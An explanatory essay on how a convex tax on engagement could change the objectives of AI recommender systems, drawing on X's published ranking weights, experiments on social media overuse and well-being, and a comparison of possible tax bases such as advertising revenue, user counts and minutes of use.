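# Convex taxes on engagement and the objectives of AI recommender systems

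## How recommender systems pursue engagement and how a tax could reach them

A recommender system is software, usually machine-learned, that selects and orders the items a user sees. Standard examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that people spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, and cited YouTube's claim of more than a billion in 2019. They also observed that companies tune these systems to easily measured quantities, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users. Such measures of user activity, which also include likes, shares and return visits, are usually called engagement.

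An engagement tax charges a platform based on measured engagement rather than revenue or profit. The convex version would charge nothing for ordinary use and a rising rate for use above a threshold set by law. The platform would then gain less from each extra minute spent by someone who already uses the service heavily, so it would have a reason to build a recommender that no longer optimizes for those minutes.

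No country is known to levy a convex tax on engagement. Evidence about how recommender systems work comes from published code and research on platforms. The account of how a tax would reach them rests on economic reasoning, with a few real cases that bear on individual steps in that reasoning.

### One feed request

X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented platform because it has published large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and several times since. The documentation for its May 2026 release describes what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed (X, 2026).

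The system first fetches the user's recent engagement history and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two pools, recent posts from followed accounts and posts from everyone else. To search the second pool, a model converts the user and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

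Next, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways: liking it, replying to it, reposting it, sharing it, lingering on it, reporting it, or following or muting its author. The system combines these estimates into a single ranking score, sorts the posts by that score and keeps the top ones. A last check removes spam, deleted posts and violent material.

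The numbers of candidates and predictions have changed between releases. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 code and found about 1,700 candidates per request and 15 predicted actions. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, counts a few thousand candidates and about 60 predictions. The ranking selects 50 of those candidates, and 35 are shown. The other 15 are there to replace any that the final check removes.

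### The ranking score

The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform attaches to that action. For a few quantities, such as viewing time, p is an expected amount instead. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces an older formula of the same form as X's from leaked TikTok documents. It added the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to weighted expected playtime.

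For a long time, outsiders could see the form of the scoring formula but not its current weights. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights that all defaulted to zero, with the working values supplied from outside the code. The August 2026 release included the weights, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table gives the August figures as Social Media Today relayed them, except for the weight on viewing time, which comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It also gives early December figures from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a later release by Mick, an X user. A dash marks a weight that Mick does not list.

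| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | – |
| Blocking the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

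Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. A claim that circulated after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), therefore misreads the weights. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for such a small probability to affect the score.

The weight on viewing time looks negligible and isn't. Take two posts with invented predictions and the August weights. Post A has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and 40 expected seconds of viewing, which gives 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.235. Post B has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and 5 expected seconds, which gives 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.22. Post A ranks higher, and most of its score is time. Halve the weight on seconds to 0.002 and A drops to 0.155 while B drops only to 0.21, so the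 order reverses. (The real system adjusts the sum afterwards, for instance by multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by one author.)

The recommender has two parts, predictions and weights. Training makes the predictions more accurate. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights, based on experiments, user surveys and their own sense of quality. Employees can choose badly. For example, when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of an ordinary like, and internal evidence later tied the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity.

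Weights are also easy to change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms adjust them frequently. By Mick's record, X's penalty for "not interested" took five different values between August and early December 2026. This is encouraging for a tax, because the part of the system that encodes what the company wants is a short list of numbers that staff already revise every few weeks.

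### Why an advertising business wants minutes

Most social media platforms are free to use and make their money from advertising. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, attribute the design of recommenders to this business model. A platform that cannot charge its users more has a strong incentive to raise what advertisers will pay, and advertisers pay for attention. Clicks, likes and watch time are reliable signs of attention, so the recommender maximises their predicted value. According to Cooper and Arnao, the two key metrics in TikTok's system are time spent on the app and continued use over time.

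The feed's layout ties advertising revenue fairly directly to the time users spend scrolling. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code inserts advertisements and other modules at fixed positions among the ranked posts, so a user who scrolls further sees more of them. To use invented figures, if a feed shows one advertisement for every two minutes of scrolling and an advertiser pays 1 cent for each, ten more minutes bring in 5 cents and cost the platform little. The link is looser in practice, because a platform can also change how many advertisements it shows per minute, and an advertiser may pay less for a tired user's tenth view than for the first.

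This incentive can shape the product even if nobody at the company sets out to maximise minutes. Platforms choose most changes by A/B test. They show the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, compare the groups on a few chosen metrics, and keep the version that does better. X's code supports this by allowing ranking parameters to take different values for different experiment groups. If the deciding metric is time spent or advertising revenue, the product drifts over hundreds of tests towards whatever keeps people using it longest. Platforms also survey users about what they value, which could counteract this drift, but Cooper and Arnao point out that engagement produces far more data and so gets far more emphasis.

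A recommender can hold people's attention for longer without pleasing them more. Cooper and Arnao compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a guest's bowl of crisps because the guest keeps emptying it, although the guest had meant to eat less. Experiments on self-control test how common this is. Cooper and Arnao blame weak competition, and their remedies include antitrust enforcement, interoperability between services and rules on manipulative design. Their own example suggests that a new rival may not be enough, because TikTok's rise pushed competitors to build new recommenders that also maximise predicted engagement. A tax starts from much the same diagnosis but would instead reduce the profit from each additional minute of use.

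### The vocabulary of the tax

A tax base is the measured quantity that a tax falls on. A hypothetical tariff can illustrate most of the other terms used here from the economics of taxation. For each user, the platform pays nothing on the first 60 minutes of use each day, 1 cent a minute from 60 to 120 minutes, and 2 cents a minute beyond that.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | A cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction | A false rumour in a feed harms someone who has never opened the app |
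| Internality | A cost that people impose on their own future selves, for example through poor self-control | A user scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it at work |
| Pigouvian tax | A tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others | If a tonne of smoke does $30 of damage to the neighbours, the factory pays $30 a tonne |
| Marginal tax rate | The extra tax due on one more unit of the tax base | Under the tariff, a user's 90th minute costs the platform 1 cent |
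| Convex tax | A tax whose marginal rate never falls, and somewhere rises, as the base grows | The tariff's rates run from 0 to 1 to 2 cents |
| Kink | A point where the marginal tax rate jumps | At 60 minutes the rate goes from 0 to 1 cent, while the total bill starts from zero |
| Notch | A point where the total tax bill jumps | A different law might charge 50 cents as soon as a user's day passes 60 minutes |

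Strictly speaking, a Pigouvian tax corrects only for harm to others (externalities). Much of the concern over overuse is about harm users do to themselves (internalities), so the case for taxing it is less standard.

### From the tax bill to the trained model

A tax on engagement affects a recommender only indirectly, through the company that pays it. The tax changes the profit from heavy use, so managers change the targets they set and engineers change the weights. The model then retrains on the behaviour that the altered feed produces.

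The change in profit would first affect a company's decisions in A/B testing. In the invented example above, the company earns half a cent of advertising revenue per minute and pays a tax of 1 cent per minute beyond the first 60. Suppose one proposed change to the feed adds ten minutes a day for people who now spend 20, and another adds ten minutes for people who now spend 90. Without the tax, each change earns 5 cents per affected user, so a test that measures only revenue rates them equally. With the tax, the change for light users still earns 5 cents, but the change for heavy users loses 5. If the company judges its experiments on revenue after tax, it will drop the change for heavy users without having to decide whether they are addicted.

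Engineers could also build the tax into the score itself. A weight on viewing time that shrinks as the user's daily total climbs would fit better than a flat cut, because the tax depends on how long the user has already been on the service that day. X's code suggests that this is feasible, since it already raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by someone whom the viewer follows and who follows back. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the code passes the viewer's subscription status to the system that sets ranking parameters. In a recommender that learns from a single reward, such as expected watch time, engineers would subtract the expected tax from the reward instead.

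The predictor would change last and least directly. It would still forecast what users will do, but people who see different posts behave differently, and their behaviour becomes the next round of training data.

Real cases show that parts of this path work. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that Meta maintained for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost all the US states. Meta was responding to legal pressure rather than a price, and the new settings may not have changed the ranking. The reply weight is a closer case. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been leading the system to show people more ragebait, and that X had responded with a "15x boost" to the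 reply predictor for friends' posts, though the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which only quadruples it. Bier said ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) says its reporter had not noticed the drop.

The tax may not give the platform a reason to reduce heavy use. If a heavy user's extra minute earns 3 cents and the tax takes 1, the minute is still profitable, so the platform pays the tax and changes nothing. It may also recover part of the tax by charging advertisers more, or show more advertisements per minute until the taxed minutes are profitable again. Managers who do want to cut heavy use might change notifications or autoplay instead of the recommender. That could still reduce overuse, but it would not change the AI system's objective.

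Changing a ranking system's weights may also have little effect on the feed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation, using posts about the 2024 US election, and then applied the August 2026 weights for replies and quotes. The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5, but the order of posts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. They had earlier tried 2,083 combinations of weights to find one that would narrow the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources, and 74.3% of the combinations widened it. They narrowed the advantage by changing the form of the score, adding a gate that holds a post back unless the system expects it to draw enough replies and quotes. They measured the credibility of sources rather than minutes of use, so the figures do not carry over to a tax, but the reason behind them probably does. In a weighted sum,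 any kind of engagement can substitute for any other, so a post that loses points for viewing time can regain them through replies, which also keep people on the app.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether engineers had changed the weights. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the 2025 code depends on something X did not release, and note that nobody outside a company can confirm that it runs the code it publishes. Later releases are more complete but still have gaps. For example, Mick found that the switch for one new ranking penalty was missing from the December code. A tax would suit this situation better than a rule about algorithms, because the authority can charge for measured minutes without knowing the weights. But the authority would have to trust the platform's own count of minutes.

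## Measuring the harm from additional engagement

A convex tax requires marginal harm, the harm from one more minute, to rise with use. The illustrative tariff charges a platform nothing for a user's 30th minute of the day, 1 cent for the 90th and 2 cents for the 130th. Those rates make sense only if the 130th minute does more harm than the 90th and the 30th does little or none. Heavy users could be worse off than light users even if marginal harm were constant. If every minute did 1 cent of harm, someone who spent four hours a day on an app would suffer four times as much harm as someone who spent one hour, and a flat tax of 1 cent a minute would be the right response.

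Researchers have mostly studied whether social media does harm at all, which is an easier question than how the harm changes as engagement increases. Some of their experiments, surveys and models are still relevant to the harder question.

### Paying people to use less

The most detailed estimate of overuse comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. Their measure of social media use included time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

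They randomly assigned two treatments. In the first, they paid participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, or about 8% less. The economists take this as a sign of habit formation, since using less now made it easier to use less later.

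The second treatment gave participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked an app once its time ran out. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants used it, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone willing to pay to restrict their own behaviour presumably expects to lack self-control otherwise, so this is fairly direct evidence of an internality.

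Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That implies average use of just over two and a half hours a day. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

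The experiment paid users, so it provides only limited evidence about a tax on platforms. At $2.50 an hour, participants earned about 4 cents for each minute they gave up. A tax of 4 cents a minute on the platform would pay users nothing, and use would fall only if the company changed its product. The 39% reduction therefore doesn't predict how much such a tax would reduce use. The persistence of the effect is more useful, because it suggests that a less compelling feed would keep reducing use by weakening habits.

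Using less made people slightly better off. Both groups reported less mindless use and less lost sleep. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in the paid group and by 0.04 in the group with limits, although the second gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger gain is roughly 25 to 40% of the gain from psychological treatments such as self-help or individual therapy. It came mostly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Experiments in which people quit a platform altogether give similar results. Allcott and colleagues cite gains of 0.09 from four weeks without Facebook and about 0.05 from a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram.

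The two treatments also allow a crude test of convexity. If the last minutes of the day do the most harm, a small cut should bring more benefit per minute than a large one, because it removes the worst minutes first. Over the weeks the surveys covered, the group with limits used 24 minutes a day less, and the paid group 56 minutes less. Both groups gained about 0.0016 standard deviations per minute, as they would if marginal harm were constant. I don't put much weight on this, because the smaller gain is so uncertain and participants with limits chose which minutes to give up.

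The experiment has other limitations, most of which Allcott and colleagues point out. It took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was unusually high, although participants' feelings about their phone use had changed little since 2019. Short videos have spread to most platforms since then. The sample included no one under 18 and was not representative of American adults, but reweighting it to match them raised the estimate of overuse. Researchers also guided participants through setting their time limits, so the same tool would probably have less effect if people had to find it in a settings menu themselves.

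### What a minute of overuse costs

Allcott and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that self-control problems reduce welfare by $4.62 per person over three weeks. Across 254 million American users, that is about $20.3 billion a year. Spread over each person's 48 excess minutes a day, the loss is a little under half a cent per excess minute.

Half a cent is the average harm per extra minute, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the last minutes to do more harm than the first. Suppose a user's ideal is 107 minutes a day, the point at which another minute on the app is worth exactly as much to the user as the best alternative. The 108th minute is worth almost as much as the alternative, so it does almost no harm. If each further minute is less rewarding than the one before, the 155th does noticeably more. Diminishing returns are therefore enough to make marginal harm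 start at zero and rise. If the value of a minute declines linearly, the last minute does twice the average harm, or about 0.9 cents.

This is a good argument for a convex tax, but the curve measures harm from each user's own ideal amount of use. A tax that starts at 60 minutes a day would miss the overuse of someone who wants to spend 20 minutes and spends 60. It would also tax the platform for two of the three hours spent by someone who wants to spend three. The experiment's estimates are grouped by excess minutes rather than total minutes, so they don't show how often heavy use and overuse coincide.

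### Wanted and unwanted minutes

Minutes also differ in quality. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with a reflective side and an impulsive side. At first, the reflective side enjoys the session. Each item is worth v to it, compared with W for whatever else the user could be doing, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until the impulsive side lets go. Each item hooks the impulsive side with probability p, and every extra item then costs W and gives nothing back. For a user who chooses to visit, the expected value and length of a session are:

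value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the average session lasts 11 items and is worth 4 to the user. The platform can stretch it to 14 items by holding the user's genuine interest for longer (q = 0.923), which raises the value to 5.5. It can also reach 14 items by making the feed harder to put down (p = 0.8), which lowers the value to 1. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same gain from both changes. If p rises above 0.83, the user is better off staying away, which is the model's explanation for why devoted users suddenly quit.

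The model partly supports a tax rate that rises within a session, because the longer a session has run, the more likely the user's reflective side has had enough. With the harder-to-put-down feed, the expected net value of the next item starts at 0.5 and falls towards −0.17. With the original feed it falls only to 0.33, so an extra item remains worthwhile on average however long the session lasts. A single rate schedule would tax both feeds alike.

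In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking departs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets of tweets in random order.

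The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. In Twitter's internal tests, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the service. These results suggest that the algorithm increased time spent on Twitter but barely increased satisfaction.

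That doesn't show that heavy use is worse than light use, because the study compared the tops of two feeds, not the start and end of a long session. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Users' stated preferences are an imperfect measure too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by those preferences, the feed became less angry and partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

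Users could train the algorithm themselves by skipping what they don't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that this works only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the algorithm steers everyone else. An extra click that signals disapproval makes training the algorithm much easier, and X's "not interested" button is roughly such a signal.

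### Harm to people who would rather nobody used it

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for individual platforms in the United States. The $20 billion of overuse looks modest next to those sums, but the usual calculation of surplus takes everyone else's use as given. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses a large cost to non-users.

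Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment behind that argument in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part on their campus to give it up together. The answers could lead to real payments and deactivations, so students had a reason to be truthful. Negative figures in the table mean students would pay to be rid of the platform.

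| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if others carry on as before | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if other participants are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users, compared with the whole campus quitting | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, compared with the whole campus quitting | −$43 | −$9 |

So the average user wanted access while others had it, but would have paid to remove the platform for everyone. Among users who preferred a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of students preferred a world without a maps app, which was included for comparison. Individual users' valuations did not always match their stated preferences. By their valuations, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer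 a world without it. College students may also feel more pressure than older adults to stay on a platform because others use it.

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this harm to the number of people on a platform, which makes staying off it worse. If they are right, a user's first few minutes may harm others more than their third hour, because those minutes bring the user onto the platform. A convex tax with a threshold would exempt those first minutes. The experiment supports some tax on social media, as they say, but it compared having a platform with not having it, so it provides no evidence on whether the rate should rise with use. They also note that each user makes the platform more valuable to other users, so even a small tax would hurt some people while helping others.

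Valuations also depend on how researchers ask the question. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, discusses evidence that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand in payment to stop using it. The small amount they would pay may mean that many of them regard the time as wasted.

### The shape of the curve

The largest body of data on hours of use comes from PISA, an international survey of school students. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analyses answers from more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. The table gives their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, by hours of social media use on a weekday.

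| Group | None | Under 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, all countries | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 6.26 | 6.07 |
| Girls, Western Europe | 6.41 | 6.60 | 6.57 | 6.35 | 6.09 | 5.75 |
| Girls, UK and Ireland | 5.93 | 6.37 | 6.29 | 5.85 | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| Boys, all countries | 7.09 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.20 |
| Boys, Western Europe | 7.20 | 7.46 | 7.48 | 7.29 | 7.27 | 7.00 |
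| Boys, Middle East and North Africa | 6.35 | 6.43 | 6.40 | 6.65 | 6.69 | 6.55 |

Life satisfaction is usually highest among light users and lower among both non-users and heavy users. If the level of use caused these differences, harm would be U-shaped, which would fit a tax that exempts ordinary use.

The right-hand side gets steeper for some groups but not for others. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) converts the bands into 0.5, 2, 4, 6 and 7.5 hours. For Western European girls, each extra hour is then associated with a drop of 0.02 points among the lightest users, rising to 0.11, 0.13 and 0.23 with heavier use, which is the pattern a convex tax requires. For girls in all countries, the drops are 0.05, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.13, which is closer to a straight line. For boys in all countries, the total drop from the lightest to the heaviest users is 0.19 points,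 and in the Middle East and North Africa the heaviest users are slightly more satisfied than the lightest.

Even the Western European result depends on a guess that girls who reported "more than seven" hours average 7.5. If they average nine, the last drop shrinks from 0.23 to 0.11 per hour and the curve stops getting steeper. The reported hours are also unreliable. Helliwell and colleagues found that students' hours across seven internet activities added up to more than three times the total they gave elsewhere in the survey.

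Averages also don't show how much heavy users differ from one another. Worldwide, girls who used social media for seven hours or more were 49% more likely than light users to report low life satisfaction (4 or below), and boys were 44% more likely. Yet Twenge and colleagues found that the heaviest users, especially boys, were also more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10. A tax based on hours can't distinguish heavy users who are satisfied with their lives from those who aren't.

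None of this establishes causation, and Helliwell and colleagues describe their own curves as simple correlations. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media because they lack friends or other things to do, and accounting for that would make the decline at high use less steep. The case for a high top rate depends on that part of the curve. Selection could also hide a real effect. If people who benefit more from social media use it more, the comparison across people can look flat even when each extra hour does a person more harm than the last.

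What people do online seems to matter as much as how long they do it. In the PISA data, life satisfaction falls faster with hours of social media, gaming and browsing for fun than with hours of communication, news, learning and making content. In Mexico, people who use WhatsApp and Facebook more often tend to be more satisfied with their lives, while use of X, Instagram and TikTok is generally associated with more negative emotions. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a weak and a strong sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between heavy and light users of social media.

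### Why small trials may miss large effects

Sceptics argue that something other than social media must account for most of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. According to Felton's (2026) summary of their case in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, trials that ask people to quit find only slight improvements, and the correlations between use and mental health are also slight. Others doubt the way experts have summarised the research. In a chapter that Helliwell and colleagues summarise, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

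In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the damage is widespread enough to affect whole populations. They cite seven lines of evidence, including surveys, company documents, trials and natural experiments. They count direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion as well as depression. The direct harms could justify regulation even if they depend little on time spent, since one threatening message can seriously harm someone who opens an app for five minutes.

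Felton takes no position on whether the trial effects are small, but argues that they answer a different question. Most trials measure what happens when people quit for a few weeks after years of use. The worry about teenagers concerns joining at a young age and staying for years. Someone who has learned to compare themselves constantly with others may not unlearn it in three weeks. Trials also usually change one person's use while that person's friends carry on as before. Felton separates two effects, each averaged over the population:

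local effect = outcome if one person quits − outcome if nobody quits

global effect = outcome if everyone quits − outcome if nobody quits

The effect of one person cutting back can differ widely from the effect of everyone cutting back. Felton compares a local trial to asking one resident of a badly ventilated building full of smokers to give up cigarettes. That resident still breathes everyone else's smoke. Likewise, a teenager who leaves Instagram still sees posts on friends' phones, may catch their anxiety, and has fewer people to meet offline if those friends are all online.

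Some evidence for effects of this kind also comes from outside the campus experiment. In another chapter that Helliwell and colleagues summarise, Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy used differences in local internet speed to isolate the effect of internet use in 30 European countries. They found a strongly negative effect for people born since the late 1990s and a slightly positive one for baby boomers. Internet use was beneficial where few of a person's peers used social media and became more harmful as more of them did. This harm rises with other people's use, whereas the illustrative tariff depends on each user's own minutes.

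Felton's argument weakens the case against large effects without showing that they exist. The benefits of quitting might fade as people get used to them, and some responses to mass use, such as better time-limit tools, may already be reducing the harm. The effect of a convex tax would also fall somewhere between the two effects in the formulas. The tax would apply to every user of a platform at once, but it would reduce heavy use and leave most people's accounts open, so much of the pressure to join would remain.

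Felton recommends trials that randomise whole schools, with every student in some of them encouraged to stay off social media. Comparing students who quit with those who carry on measures the total harm of the habit, but a tax authority setting a rising rate needs to know how much harm each additional hour adds. To measure that, a trial would have to assign cuts of different sizes, perhaps 30 minutes a day in some schools and 90 in others.

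## Choosing what to tax

Tax authorities can't measure harm directly, so a law has to tax something they can measure. The platform will look for the cheapest way to reduce whatever is taxed. A good tax base follows harm fairly closely before the tax is imposed, and the cheapest ways to reduce the base also reduce harm. The main candidates are advertising revenue, the number of users, minutes per user, interactions such as shares, and exposure to harmful content. Few of these taxes exist, so predictions about how platforms would respond rest mostly on economic reasoning.

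### Advertising revenue

The economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax on digital advertising revenue in a 2019 newspaper article. According to Brookings, a think tank, Romer hoped it would push large platforms towards other business models, such as ad-free subscriptions. In a 2021 policy brief, he proposed a marginal rate that would be zero below $5 billion of revenue and would rise in steps of $5–10 billion.

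Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, recommend a flat 50% tax on annual revenue above $500 million. Their threshold is much lower than Romer's because they think smaller social media companies can do the same damage. They would tax revenue rather than profit because multinationals can move profits to tax havens.

Members of the US Congress have introduced similar bills. Representative Jake Auchincloss's H.R. 6335 would take 50% of a company's US digital advertising receipts above $2.5 billion, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The House referred it to two committees on 1 December 2025, and Congress Docket's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) lists no action since.

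Senator Chris Murphy's In Real Life (IRL) Act, announced on 24 September 2026, comes closer to taxing recommender systems. It would tax only social platforms that use automated systems to promote content based on users' personal data. *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (MediaPost, 2026) reports rates of 10% to 50% for platforms with at least $500 million in advertising revenue. The 50% rate would apply above $10 billion, according to *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social Isolation* (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, 2026). The tax would pay for parks, libraries, clubs and other places where people meet.

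| Proposal | Revenue free of tax | Marginal rate above that |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | $5 billion | Rises in steps, to about 60% for Facebook and Google on 2021 figures |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | $500 million | 50% |
| Auchincloss (H.R. 6335) | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| Murphy (IRL Act) | $500 million | 10% to 50%, with the top rate above $10 billion |

Murphy's office published the text of the IRL Act with the announcement. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of committee action on the bill. Like H.R. 6335, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

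A tax on revenue takes a share of what each minute earns, so a profitable minute usually stays profitable. In the earlier invented example, ten extra minutes brought in 5 cents of advertising at little cost. A 50% tax leaves the platform with 2.5 cents, so it still prefers the feed that adds the ten minutes. Romer's and Murphy's schedules are convex in the company's total revenue rather than in each person's use, so the top rate applies equally to a light user's fifth minute and a heavy user's 200th.

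The platform could lower its tax bill by charging for subscriptions, which is what Acemoglu and Johnson want. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in the same revenue at 20 minutes a day as at three hours, so the platform no longer earns more directly from extra minutes. It probably still benefits indirectly, since heavy users are less likely to cancel.

A company could also split itself up. Murphy's office presents this as a legitimate way to pay less, and Romer's schedule encourages it too. Under the IRL Act, a company with $20 billion of advertising revenue would owe the top rate on half of it, while two companies with $10 billion each would owe nothing at that rate. Acemoglu and Johnson's flat tax gives much less reason to split, because each new company gains only another $500 million exemption, which saves $250 million in tax. They also doubt that splitting would help users, since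 they expect three companies with Meta's business model to have similar effects on mental health and extremism.

A platform could also avoid the IRL Act's tax by switching off its personalised feed. Murphy's office gives Facebook's former chronological feed as an example. This would probably reduce heavy use, as Twitter's internal tests of its ranked feed suggest. But the exemption applies only if the platform switches off personalisation entirely. A platform with $30 billion of advertising revenue would owe at least $10 billion, the tax on its revenue above $10 billion, so it would gain from switching off its recommender if doing so cost it less than a third of its revenue. If a chronological feed cost much more than that, the platform would keep the recommender and pay the tax. It would then have no reason to make the recommender milder, because halving the weight on viewing time would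 not reduce the tax rate. Based on MediaPost's description, a feed that showed everyone the same highly engaging posts might also escape the tax, since it would not use personal data.

### Users and minutes

A tax on the number of users is simple to administer. Illinois included one based on monthly users in its 2026 budget (Cortright 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies*). A platform can lower the bill only by having fewer users. It would start by shedding those who bring in less advertising revenue than they cost in tax, mostly people who visit rarely. The tax is the same for someone who opens the app once a month as for someone who scrolls for four hours a day, so additional time on the app is untaxed.

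This tax base does suit the harm that Bursztyn and colleagues found on campuses, where other people's use of a platform hurts those who stay away, but it would do little to reduce overuse.

A tax can also apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) warns that companies above such a threshold might split their services into smaller products, and that a small platform below it could use highly addictive techniques without paying the tax. The paper adds that splitting a service could still help a little, because moving from one app to another gives people a natural moment to stop.

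A tax on minutes per user puts a price on what the recommender maximises. Carnovale and Ramirez have proposed a version that charges platforms for each user's time above a threshold. A platform could lower its bill by reducing the weight its recommender gives to viewing time, turning off autoplay, adding stopping points or ending notifications to people close to the threshold. All of these reduce heavy use without anyone having to judge what people watch.

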